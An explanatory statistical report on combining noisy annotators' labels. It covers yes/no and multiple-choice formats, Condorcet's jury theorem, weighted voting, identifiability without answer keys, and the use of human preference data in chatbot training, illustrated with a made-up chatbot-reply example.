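# Combining noisy annotators' answers: what yes/no, multiple-choice and ordered questions allow one to infer

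## What does combining annotators' answers involve, and why does the answer format matter?

Label aggregation combines several people's answers about the same thing into a single estimate. The people are called annotators, and each thing they label, such as an image, a sentence or a chatbot's reply, is called an item. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton observed that a crowd's collective guess of an ox's weight was accurate. Machine learning uses the practice on a much larger scale. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 people on the Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace. Chatbot developers also train their systems on large numbers of human judgements.

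Annotators make mistakes, and the correct answers are unknown. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators would not be needed if the answers were known. Every method of combining answers therefore relies on assumptions about how people err, and the assumptions it needs depend on the answer format.

### One item, four questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the first Moon landing and gets this reply: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, and all three of its astronauts walked on the surface." The second half is false, because Michael Collins stayed in orbit. Five annotators, A to E, answer four questions about the reply. For the last question, they also see a second reply, which correctly says that two astronauts walked on the surface but wrongly dates the landing to July 1968. The answers below are made up.

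| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | no | no | yes | no | yes | 3 no, 2 yes |
| Which kind of error does it contain? | wrong number | wrong person | none | wrong number | none | 2 wrong number, 2 none, 1 wrong person |
| Rate its accuracy from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | median 4, mean 3.6 |
| Is it more accurate than the rival? | no | yes | yes | no | no | 3 no, 2 yes |

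The reply fails the first question by three votes to two. On the second, the three annotators who spotted the error disagree about what to call it, and "none" ties for first place. The ratings give some information about severity. B found the error but still gave a 4, presumably because the rest of the reply is right. The rival wins the comparison because E, who saw nothing wrong with the first reply alone, noticed the difference when looking at both. The votes in that last row don't show that both replies contain an error.

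In general, there are some items and some annotators, and each annotator answers a question about some or all of the items. Each item has a true answer that the analyst cannot see, although some questions may not have a single true answer, as discussed below. An aggregation rule turns the annotators' answers about an item into one estimate of the true answer. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the simplest rule is majority vote, which picks the option that the most annotators chose. For numbers, the simplest rules are the mean and the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted).

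These rules serve as baselines because they give every annotator's answer equal weight. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, gives a toy example in which three annotators judge which of four product listings describe the same product. Of the six possible pairs, two are real matches. Majority vote gets one match wrong because two of the three annotators do. On the other, one annotator gives no answer and the other two disagree, so the tie is broken at random. One of the three annotators judges all six pairs correctly, but majority vote gives that annotator's answers no extra weight.

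### What each format permits

This report sorts questions by type, much as Zheng and colleagues do. A yes/no question offers two options. A multiple-choice question offers three or more unordered options, and the annotator picks exactly one. An ordered scale has ranked options, such as a five-point rating or a number between 0 and 100. A pairwise comparison also offers two options, but the annotator says which of two items is better.

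A question that asks annotators to tick every option that applies is a set of yes/no questions. For example, "Tick every kind of error in this reply", with three kinds listed, is three yes/no questions with eight possible patterns of ticks. Tallying each option separately loses information about those patterns. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), a study of three datasets of emotion labels, points out that vote shares preserve how often annotators used each label but not which labels they used together. An empty box is also ambiguous, since it can mean "no" or "I did not consider it".

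In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens took up the question of which calculations suit which kinds of data. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his principle as using only statistics that do not change between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. With unordered options such as "wrong number" and "wrong person", any numbering is equally valid, so an analyst can count answers and report the most common one. With ordered options, the numbering must respect the order, and the analyst can also use the median. Averaging requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing being measured.

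If only the order of the five options is meaningful, which reply has the higher mean rating can depend on how the options are numbered. The Apollo reply received 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Suppose the rival received 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The Apollo reply then leads on the mean, 3.6 to 3.4, and on the median, 4 to 3. Numbering the options 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 instead would preserve their order, but the rival would then lead on the mean, 6.4 to 5.4. The Apollo reply would still lead on the median, 7 to 6.

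Statisticians have never fully accepted this as a prohibition. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the scheme today ignore the classical criticisms of it and later developments in data analysis. Many behavioural scientists average ratings anyway, because they consider the steps of a typical scale unequal but not wildly so. Averaging ratings therefore seems to require one extra assumption, that the steps are close enough to equal. This may be harmless, but the ratings alone do not establish it. A fine scale requires the same assumption, because scores from −100 to 100 for the anger in a text have no unit that is the same for everyone, as the metre is in estimates of Mount Everest's height.

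Order also has a benefit. Unlike unordered options, ordered categories have neighbors, so a wrong answer can be a near miss. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats an answer in the category next to the true one as generally less harmful than other errors.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may differ because of random slips, systematic bias, careless or hostile answering, or a real difference of view.

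A slip is a mistake that the same person would probably not repeat. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another because they are tired or distracted. Slips average out with more annotators or more rounds.

Bias produces the same error repeatedly. In another example from Harvey and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. When a whole group shares a bias, for instance because everyone misreads an unclear instruction in the same way, recruiting more annotators from that group only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Harvey and colleagues therefore do not accept agreement as proof that labels are correct.

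Zheng and colleagues distinguish spammers, who answer at random to collect the pay, from malicious annotators, who give wrong answers on purpose. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, mention annotators who choose labels strategically to earn more. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, who talked more about honest mistakes caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. The sample was small and not chosen to be representative, so the interviews can't show how common cheating is.

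Annotators can also disagree persistently without anyone being wrong. Two annotators can both understand the sentence "You're being ridiculous" but disagree about whether it is offensive, and still disagree if asked again next month.

Chew and colleagues put most of this into symbols. The error of annotator i on item j at time t is

β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where β_j stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ_i for the annotator's stable tendencies and σ_ijt for momentary noise. For questions of opinion they replace the shared truth μ_j with a personal one, μ_j + δ_ij. They tried the model on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later the same four people reviewed all the labels, their own included. Measured against the consensus label, errors clustered mostly by item: the standard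 deviation, on the log-odds scale, was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. Measured against each annotator's own later verdict, the figures were 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Four people are a thin basis for any estimate of how annotators vary, but the reversal is large. The apparent source of the errors changed with the definition of truth.

Asking people the same questions twice helps distinguish slips from their actual views. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 annotators repeat four language tasks after two weeks. On average, they matched their own earlier answers 74.2 percent of the time and each other's answers 66.7 percent of the time. If people contradict themselves on a quarter of the items, much of their disagreement with others probably doesn't reflect different views. The researchers had chosen items with a record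 of disagreement, so these rates will not apply to ordinary data. They had also hoped to identify subjective items by finding those where annotators repeated their own answers but disagreed with each other. However, when experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories did not match the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed about the sorting.

Annotators can lose pay if managers misjudge the cause of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and rejected many people's work, when the more likely causes of such widespread disagreement were unclear instructions or items that nobody could have judged.

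### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Annotator C called the Apollo reply correct. C may have skimmed it, may not know about Collins, may click "yes" on everything, or may think that one small error does not make a reply incorrect. We can't tell which from one answer, and whether we could tell from a thousand more depends on the questions asked.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Suppose a single annotator checks chatbot replies and marks 38 percent of them incorrect. Suppose also that she is right with the same probability p whether or not the reply is correct, an assumption known as the symmetric-error model. If a share π of the replies really is incorrect, then

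share marked incorrect = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

If 30 percent of replies are incorrect and accuracy is 80 percent, this comes to 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. If 20 percent are incorrect and accuracy is 70 percent, it also comes to 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38.

The figure of 38 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points after 100 replies and half a point after 10,000. More data reduces that uncertainty, but more answers from this annotator cannot decide between the two explanations, because both predict the same 38 percent. The analyst needs another kind of data, such as some replies that an expert has already checked, or other annotators' answers about the same replies. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three annotators are enough under suitable conditions, except that the analyst still needs some outside reason to decide which label is which.

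### Conditional independence

Other annotators help only if they do not all make the same mistakes. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error says nothing about another's. For answers a₁ to a_M and a true answer y,

P(a₁, …, a_M | y) = P(a₁ | y) × … × P(a_M | y)

Under this assumption, annotators may still agree most of the time because they are all looking at the same item, but the item's true answer must explain all of that agreement.

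Assuming conditional independence makes the problem small enough to solve. Five annotators choosing among four options can produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and a model without restrictions needs 4,092 probabilities to describe how likely each combination is for each of the four possible truths. Under conditional independence, each annotator needs only a confusion matrix, a table of how often he or she gives each answer for each truth, and the total falls to 60. The odds from each annotator can also be multiplied. If a reply is equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand, and three annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time all call it incorrect, the odds that it is incorrect become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three relied on the same web page, their answers count as one annotator's, and the odds are only 4 to 1.

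Ibrahim and colleagues tabulate 18 aggregation methods, 15 of which assume conditional independence. They add that plain majority vote implicitly assumes independence too. Real annotators often violate this assumption, because people with the same training tend to make the same errors and a misleading item can lead everyone to err at once. Chew and colleagues found that errors cluster by item, which violates the assumption if one accepts the consensus label as the truth.

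### How human feedback trains AI systems

Much of the current interest in these questions comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe in statistical terms. Developers first train a language model on example replies written by people. Annotators then see two replies to the same prompt and say which is better. In one such pair, a user had asked who the president of South Africa was, and the annotator preferred the reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that named Jacob Zuma. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, which gives any reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

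P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same, so comparisons identify only the differences between scores. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. They add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because training could otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model.

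The formula gives the same result whatever caused a split vote. If 60 percent of annotators prefer one reply, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether the other 40 percent made a mistake or wanted something else. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public preference datasets still keep only one label per comparison, either from a single annotator or from a consensus.

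## What can be inferred from yes/no answers?

A yes/no question allows only two mistakes, answering "yes" when the truth is "no" and the reverse, so it is the easiest format to analyse. It is also a common one. *Reliable aggregation of boolean crowdsourced tasks* (de Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky, 2015) gives the examples of asking whether a Wikipedia edit is vandalism and whether a web page is suitable for children.

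### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet studied a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. He assumed that every member is right with the same probability p and that the members' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* adds that if p is below one half, extra members make the majority less likely to be right, and a single person does best.

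The table gives the chance, in percent, that the majority is right.

| Annotators | p = 0.7 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 78 | 65 | 35 |
| 5 | 84 | 68 | 32 |
| 11 | 92 | 75 | 25 |
| 101 | over 99 | 98 | 2 |

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. With enough annotators, the share of right answers settles close to p, and any share above one half is a majority. For small groups, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of going from 2n + 1 annotators to 2n + 3:

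change in accuracy = (2n + 1 choose n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n+1) × (2p − 1)

Adding two annotators to an odd-sized group can change the majority answer only if the existing vote has a margin of one. If each annotator is independently correct with probability p, going from three annotators to five changes the majority's accuracy by 3 × (p(1 − p))² × (2p − 1). This change is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below. At p = 0.6, it is 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or 3.5 percentage points.

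If items differ in difficulty, an average accuracy above one half does not guarantee that adding annotators makes the majority vote more accurate. In an example from Liu, annotators are right 80 percent of the time on 60 percent of the items and 30 percent of the time on the rest, so one annotator is right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of three annotators is right 62.4 percent of the time and a vote of five 63.0 percent, but accuracy falls back towards 60 percent in larger groups because extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard items. Liu cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the language model GPT-3.5 answered physics questions repeatedly, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose and then fell in the same way as answers were added.

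### How much weight each annotator should get

Annotators usually differ in accuracy. The symmetric-error model allows for this by giving each annotator i a separate accuracy p_i, which is still the same whether an item's true answer is "yes" or "no". We assume for now that the analyst knows these accuracies.

Let x_i be +1 if annotator i answers "yes" and −1 if the answer is "no", and let π be the share of items for which "yes" is true. A "yes" from annotator i multiplies the odds that the truth is "yes" by p_i/(1 − p_i), and a "no" divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

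log-odds of "yes" = ln(π/(1 − π)) + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M, where w_i = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

If the sum is positive, "yes" is more likely to be the true answer. Picking the more likely answer for every pattern of annotators' responses minimizes the average number of errors, so these weights are optimal. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

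An annotator who guesses has an accuracy of 50 percent and a weight of 0. The weight is 0.85 at an accuracy of 70 percent, 2.20 at 90 percent and 4.60 at 99 percent. The weight is negative when accuracy is below 50 percent. Someone who is right 20 percent of the time gets −1.39, and their answers, once reversed, are as useful as those of someone who is right 80 percent of the time.

Take three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and suppose that "yes" and "no" items are equally common. Majority vote gives the right answer in three situations:

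- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441
- annotator 1 and exactly one of the others are right: 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378
- only annotator 1 is wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

Majority vote is right 86.8 percent of the time. The weights of annotators 2 and 3 add up to 1.69, which is less than annotator 1's 2.20, so the optimal rule always returns annotator 1's answer and is right 90 percent of the time. The two rules differ only when annotators 2 and 3 both disagree with annotator 1. Annotator 1 is the only one who is right on 8.1 percent of items and the only one who is wrong on 4.9 percent, so majority vote gets more of these items wrong than right.

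Two more annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 would raise majority vote to 89.0 percent, still worse than asking annotator 1 alone. They would raise the optimal rule to 91.7 percent, because the four weaker annotators together outweigh annotator 1 when they all disagree with annotator 1. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two annotators and balanced classes, the optimal rule is exactly as accurate as the better annotator, because it always picks that annotator's answer. The other annotator's answer only affects how confident the analyst should be.

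In practice the analyst has to estimate the accuracies, perhaps from test questions with known answers. An annotator who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but undervalues a single very accurate annotator. In the example above, the weights would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so annotator 1 could only tie with the other two combined.

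### Learning reliability without an answer key

Often there are no test questions. The analyst can still estimate reliability from how often annotators agree. Let b_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Code the unknown truth y as +1 or −1, and let s_i be +1 when annotator i is right and −1 when annotator i is wrong. Then x_i = y s_i, and for two annotators

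x₁x₂ = y² s₁s₂ = s₁s₂

because y² is always 1. The unknown truth has dropped out. The average of s_i is p_i − (1 − p_i), which is b_i, and under conditional independence the average of the product is the product of the averages:

C₁₂ = average of x₁x₂ = b₁b₂

The analyst can measure C₁₂ directly, as the share of items on which the two annotators agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third annotator makes it possible to isolate b₁:

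C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃ = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃) / (b₂b₃) = b₁²

The annotators in the example have b values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 66 percent of items, and the other two agree with each other on 58 percent, so C₁₂ = C₁₃ = 0.32 and C₂₃ = 0.16. Then b₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, which gives b₁ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. For annotator 2, b₂² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.16, which gives b₂ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.7.

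These estimates need many items. For these three annotators, the standard error of p₁ is about four percentage points after 1,000 items. Checking annotator 1 against 1,000 known answers would reduce it to about one point, so reaching the same precision without an answer key takes roughly 16 times as many items. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, build an estimator on the three-annotator identity and prove that no other method needs substantially fewer items in the hardest cases. The number required grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the other annotators' b values, so halving those values multiplies it by about 16. The number also depends on how many items the annotators have in common. If each annotator labels a random tenth of the items, any given pair shares only one item in a hundred.

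When the classes are balanced, two annotators are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Each says "yes" half the time, however good or bad they are, so the only informative number is C₁₂. A value of 0.32 fits accuracies of 90 and 70 percent, 82 and 75 percent, or 100 and 66 percent, and labeling more items would not show which pair is right. Adding a third annotator who guesses would not help, because C₁₃ and C₂₃ would both be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

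Two annotators can be enough when the classes are unbalanced. Annotator i's average answer is b_i(2π − 1), so the two averages and C₁₂ give three equations for the three unknowns b₁, b₂ and π. The analyst can then solve for all three, apart from the ambiguity described next, but only if each annotator is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items. That is a strong assumption when one kind is rare.

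Even with three annotators, the answers can't show whether the annotators are usually right or usually wrong, because both explanations predict exactly the same answers. The identity gives b₁², so b₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. The products C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃ are all positive, so the three b values must have the same sign. Either the accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, or they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 and every true label is the opposite of what the analyst supposed.

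Settling this requires an assumption from outside the answers. Bonald and Combes assume that annotators are better than chance on average. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most annotators are better than chance. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, knowing one annotator who is right more than half the time is enough. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but they cannot be checked from the answers alone. If most annotators misread "Is this reply free of errors?" as asking whether it contains errors, the method would rate those annotators as reliable and the careful readers as worse than chance.

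### Separate error rates for "yes" and "no"

An annotator who screens chatbot replies for dangerous advice may seldom flag a safe reply but still miss many dangerous ones. A single accuracy cannot describe this, so a model can instead give each annotator two numbers: the sensitivity ψ_i, the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes", and the specificity η_i, the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "no". Researchers call this the two-coin model, as opposed to the one-coin (symmetric-error) model (Li and Yu, 2014, *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*).

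With M annotators, the unknowns are 2M accuracies, two per annotator, and the share π of items whose true answer is "yes". The data are the frequencies of the 2^M possible answer patterns. Since these add up to 1, only 2^M − 1 of them are free to vary.

| Annotators | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two annotators leave too many unknowns. Three supply just enough frequencies, although equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to find one. Let d_i = ψ_i + η_i − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and equals b_i when the two accuracies are the same. With answers coded as +1 and −1,

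covariance of i and j = 4π(1 − π) d_i d_j

three-way covariance of i, j and k = 8π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d_i d_j d_k

The three-annotator identity, applied to covariances, gives each d_i multiplied by √(4π(1 − π)). Dividing the three-way covariance by the product of those three results leaves (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)), which depends only on π. Once the analyst has π and d_i, the rest follows from how often annotator i says "yes":

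ψ_i = share of "yes" answers + (1 − π)d_i

and η_i = 1 + d_i − ψ_i. None of the three annotators may be a pure guesser, and the analyst still has to assume that most are better than chance, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout fits equally well. From four annotators on, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so the data can contradict the model, for instance when some annotators copy each other.

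The extra parameters matter most when true "yes" items are rare. Suppose 5 percent of replies are dangerous and three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98, so each is right on 96.1 percent of all replies. One marks a reply as dangerous and the other two mark it as safe. The odds that the reply is dangerous start at 1 to 19. The "yes" multiplies them by 0.6/0.02, or 30, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.98, or 0.41, which gives a 21 percent chance of danger. An analyst who used only the 96.1 percent accuracy would cancel the "yes" against one "no" and arrive at 0.2 percent, about a hundred times too low.

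Adding annotators can make detection worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for two true states and requires each voter to be right more than half the time in both. If sensitivity is 0.4 and specificity is 0.98, a single annotator catches 40 percent of dangerous replies, but a majority of eleven catches only 25 percent. Overall accuracy still rises from 95.1 to 96.2 percent, because the majority almost never raises a false alarm.

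Rare classes also make reliability harder to learn. The factor 4π(1 − π) in the covariance is 1 for balanced classes and 0.19 when the true answer is "yes" for 5 percent of items. For annotators who are right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of item, the variance formula of Parisi and colleagues implies that estimating a covariance with the same relative precision takes about 18 times as many items as it does with balanced classes. An answer key only partly solves the problem, because 1,000 randomly chosen replies would contain about 50 dangerous ones on which to measure sensitivity.

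Some evidence from real labels suggests that the additional parameters improve accuracy. On Bluebird, a dataset of 108 items with 39 annotators, Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates of 21.3 percent for majority vote and 12.0 percent for Dawid-Skene estimation, which uses these separate rates when there are two options. A method based on the symmetric-error model had an error rate of 27.8 percent. The methods also differ in how they estimate their parameters, so the separate rates may not explain the whole gap.

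### How fast the error rate falls

If annotators' errors are conditionally independent and the analyst knows their accuracies, the error rate falls exponentially as annotators are added. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, found the exact rate. In the symmetric-error model with many annotators, the best possible error rate behaves like

e^(−M·I), where I = −(1/M) × [ln(2√(p₁(1 − p₁))) + … + ln(2√(p_M(1 − p_M)))]

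Each annotator with accuracy p therefore multiplies the error rate by about 2√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 0.60 at 90 percent accuracy, 0.92 at 70 percent, 0.98 at 60 percent and 1 for guessing. One annotator who is right 90 percent of the time reduces the error rate about as much as six who are right 70 percent of the time.

The formula describes how quickly the error rate falls as annotators are added to a large group, but it can be far off for the error rate itself. For annotators with an accuracy of 70 percent, it gives 53 as the number needed for an error rate of 1 percent, while the exact calculation gives 31. It is more useful for estimating how many annotators to add to a group that is already large, where each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes about 26 more of these annotators. Li and Yu, and Berend and Kontorovich, prove bounds that hold for groups of any size but are loose.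 For the 31 annotators, Berend and Kontorovich's bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 7 percent.

Majority vote's error rate can also fall exponentially as annotators are added, but Gao and colleagues show that it matches the best possible exponent only when all annotators are equally accurate. Suppose half of them are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent of the time. The best exponent is 0.266 per annotator, and majority vote's is 0.168. In a large group, majority vote would need about 1.6 times as many annotators as the best method to reach the same error rate.

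The analyst can do better without knowing the accuracies exactly. Gao and colleagues prove that sufficiently good estimates also give the optimal exponent. More annotators help with this too, but only if each one labels enough items for the analyst to estimate their reliability.

### What a yes/no answer cannot carry

All of these methods try to recover a single yes or no for each item. In the Apollo example, three annotators gave the same yes/no answer even though they classified the error differently. Someone who rejected the reply because they wrongly believed the landing was in 1970 would also have given that answer. The analyst would count that person as right and raise their estimated reliability.

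Yes/no answers also don't distinguish near misses from serious errors. If one annotator approves a reply with a single small slip and another approves a reply that is entirely false, each has given one wrong "yes", and their estimated accuracy falls equally.

The share of annotators who reject a reply can indicate how serious its error is if annotators differ in how strict they are, because a more serious error exceeds more people's tolerance. But the share also depends on how easy the error is to spot, so a reply that 90 percent reject is not necessarily worse than one that 60 percent reject. For example, nearly everyone might notice a misspelt name, while only a few notice a wrong drug dose.

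The vote share does not cleanly measure ambiguity either. De Alfaro and colleagues describe each item by the probability y that a perfectly reliable annotator would see it as a "yes", and each annotator by the probability x of faithfully reporting what they saw. The chance of a "yes" is

yx + (1 − y)(1 − x)

An item with y = 0.7 labeled by annotators with x = 0.9 gets 66 percent "yes" answers, and so does an item with y = 0.9 labeled by annotators with x = 0.7. Having the same people label more items does not distinguish these cases, because the chance of a "yes" depends only on the product (2y − 1)(2x − 1). If every item were somewhat clearer and every annotator less reliable in proportion, the answers would look the same. To separate item clarity from annotator reliability, the analyst needs some items that every reliable annotator would answer in the same way.

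## What does a multiple-choice question add, and what does it cost?

Two annotators who are both wrong always give the same answer to a yes/no question, but they may pick different wrong options on a multiple-choice question, so their agreement on a multiple-choice answer is stronger evidence that they are right. However, annotators can also make many more kinds of error on a multiple-choice question, and the analyst has to estimate or assume how likely each one is.

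### Agreement as evidence

Suppose each annotator is right with probability p and wrong answers fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong options. This is the symmetric-error model with K options. Two independent annotators are both right with probability p². They agree on a wrong option with probability (1 − p)²/(K − 1), because the second annotator has to pick the same wrong option as the first. The chance that two agreeing annotators are right is therefore

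p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1))

If two annotators answer independently, are each right 60 percent of the time, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is correct 69 percent of the time with two options, 87 percent with four and 90 percent with five. They also agree less often, on 52 percent of items with two options and 40 percent with five.

These figures are for a fixed accuracy, but people usually find it harder to choose among five options than between two. Some loss of accuracy is tolerable, since with five options it could drop to 43 percent before two agreeing annotators were right only 69 percent of the time.

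The same reasoning gives the weight of a single vote. A vote for an option multiplies its odds against any particular rival by p divided by (1 − p)/(K − 1), so the weight is

w = ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

As with yes/no questions, the analyst picks the option with the largest total weight. If some options are more common than others, the analyst first adds the logarithm of each option's frequency to its total. An annotator who guesses still gets a weight of 0. An annotator who is right 40 percent of the time has a weight of −0.41 on a yes/no question, but 0.98 on a question with five options.

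In the previous section, the best rule for three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 always returned the first annotator's answer. With five options, their weights are 3.58, 2.23 and 2.23, so the two weaker annotators outweigh the strong one whenever they agree with each other. This is because they would seldom make the same mistake by chance.

### When most annotators are wrong

A plurality vote picks the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the annotators chose it, so it can be right when most annotators are wrong. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a plurality is right on a five-option question when each annotator is right 40 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

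| Annotators | Errors fall evenly on four options | All errors fall on one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 46 | 35 |
| 5 | 55 | 32 |
| 11 | 71 | 25 |
| 101 | over 99 | 2 |

The right-hand column repeats the yes/no figures for p = 0.4 because three of the five options get no votes. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the general rule for independent voters. As the group grows, a plurality becomes almost certain to be right if the true option is the single most likely vote, and almost certain to be wrong if some other option is more likely. When errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, annotators only need to be right more than 1/K of the time.

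Annotators' individual accuracy therefore does not determine the accuracy of their plurality vote. Liu proves that for any individual accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 and any question with three or more options, two groups with the same individual accuracy can differ in the accuracy of a three-person vote. With three options and an individual accuracy between one third and one half, the vote's accuracy can tend to 0 or to 1 as the group grows, depending on how the errors are divided between the two wrong options.

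The difference can be large in small groups too. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider 20 answers to one question, eight of them correct, and take a plurality vote among nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8 percent of the time if they are all different. They prove these are the lowest and highest possible values. If the question has only four wrong options, the vote does best when three of the wrong answers fall on each, and it is then right 80.1 percent of the time. Their data are answers from language models, but the counting is the same for people. An analyst who tests annotators on items with known answers should therefore record which wrong option each annotator chose, not just the number of mistakes.

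### Tempting wrong options

Let s_j be the share of errors that fall on wrong option j. For two agreeing annotators, the chance of being right becomes

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² × (s₁² + … + s_(K−1)²))

The sum of squares is 1/(K − 1) when errors are spread evenly over the wrong options and 1 when they all fall on one option. In the second case, two agreeing annotators who are each 60 percent accurate are right 69 percent of the time however many options the question offers, so adding options that nobody would choose does not make their agreement stronger evidence.

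Real errors seem to lie in between. Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, report that in a dataset of five-option questions called Web, each item's two most common answers received 80 percent of all answers, with the first chosen 2.4 times as often as the second. If every item had this split and the most common answer were always the true one, two agreeing annotators would be right 82 percent of the time. They would be right 87 percent of the time if the same number of errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, and 63 percent if the errors all fell on one.

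A tempting option also distorts estimates of reliability, since a careful annotator who chooses it looks like a careless one. Jeong and Chung separate the two with a model in which each item has a true answer and one confusing answer. An annotator with reliability r chooses between those two with probability r and otherwise guesses among all K options. Someone who is choosing between the two gets it right with probability q, which depends on the item. The chances of each answer are

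true answer: rq + (1 − r)/K

confusing answer: r(1 − q) + (1 − r)/K

any other option: (1 − r)/K

With r = 0.9, q = 0.6 and five options, these are 56, 38 and 2 percent. A method based on the symmetric-error model would estimate this annotator's accuracy on such items at 56 percent, although the annotator guesses on only 10 percent of them. One can recover the guessing rate from the unpopular options, because 2 percent on each implies guesses on 5 × 2 = 10 percent of items.

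A third option thus makes guessing detectable, so the clarity of the items can be estimated separately from the reliability of the annotators. Yes/no answers did not allow this in the model of de Alfaro and colleagues. The separation depends on two assumptions, that guesses fall evenly across the options and that annotators who are not guessing choose only between the top two answers. Jeong and Chung examined six public datasets and found some support for the second assumption. The runner-up was often nearly as common as the true answer, but the third and fourth most common answers were not.

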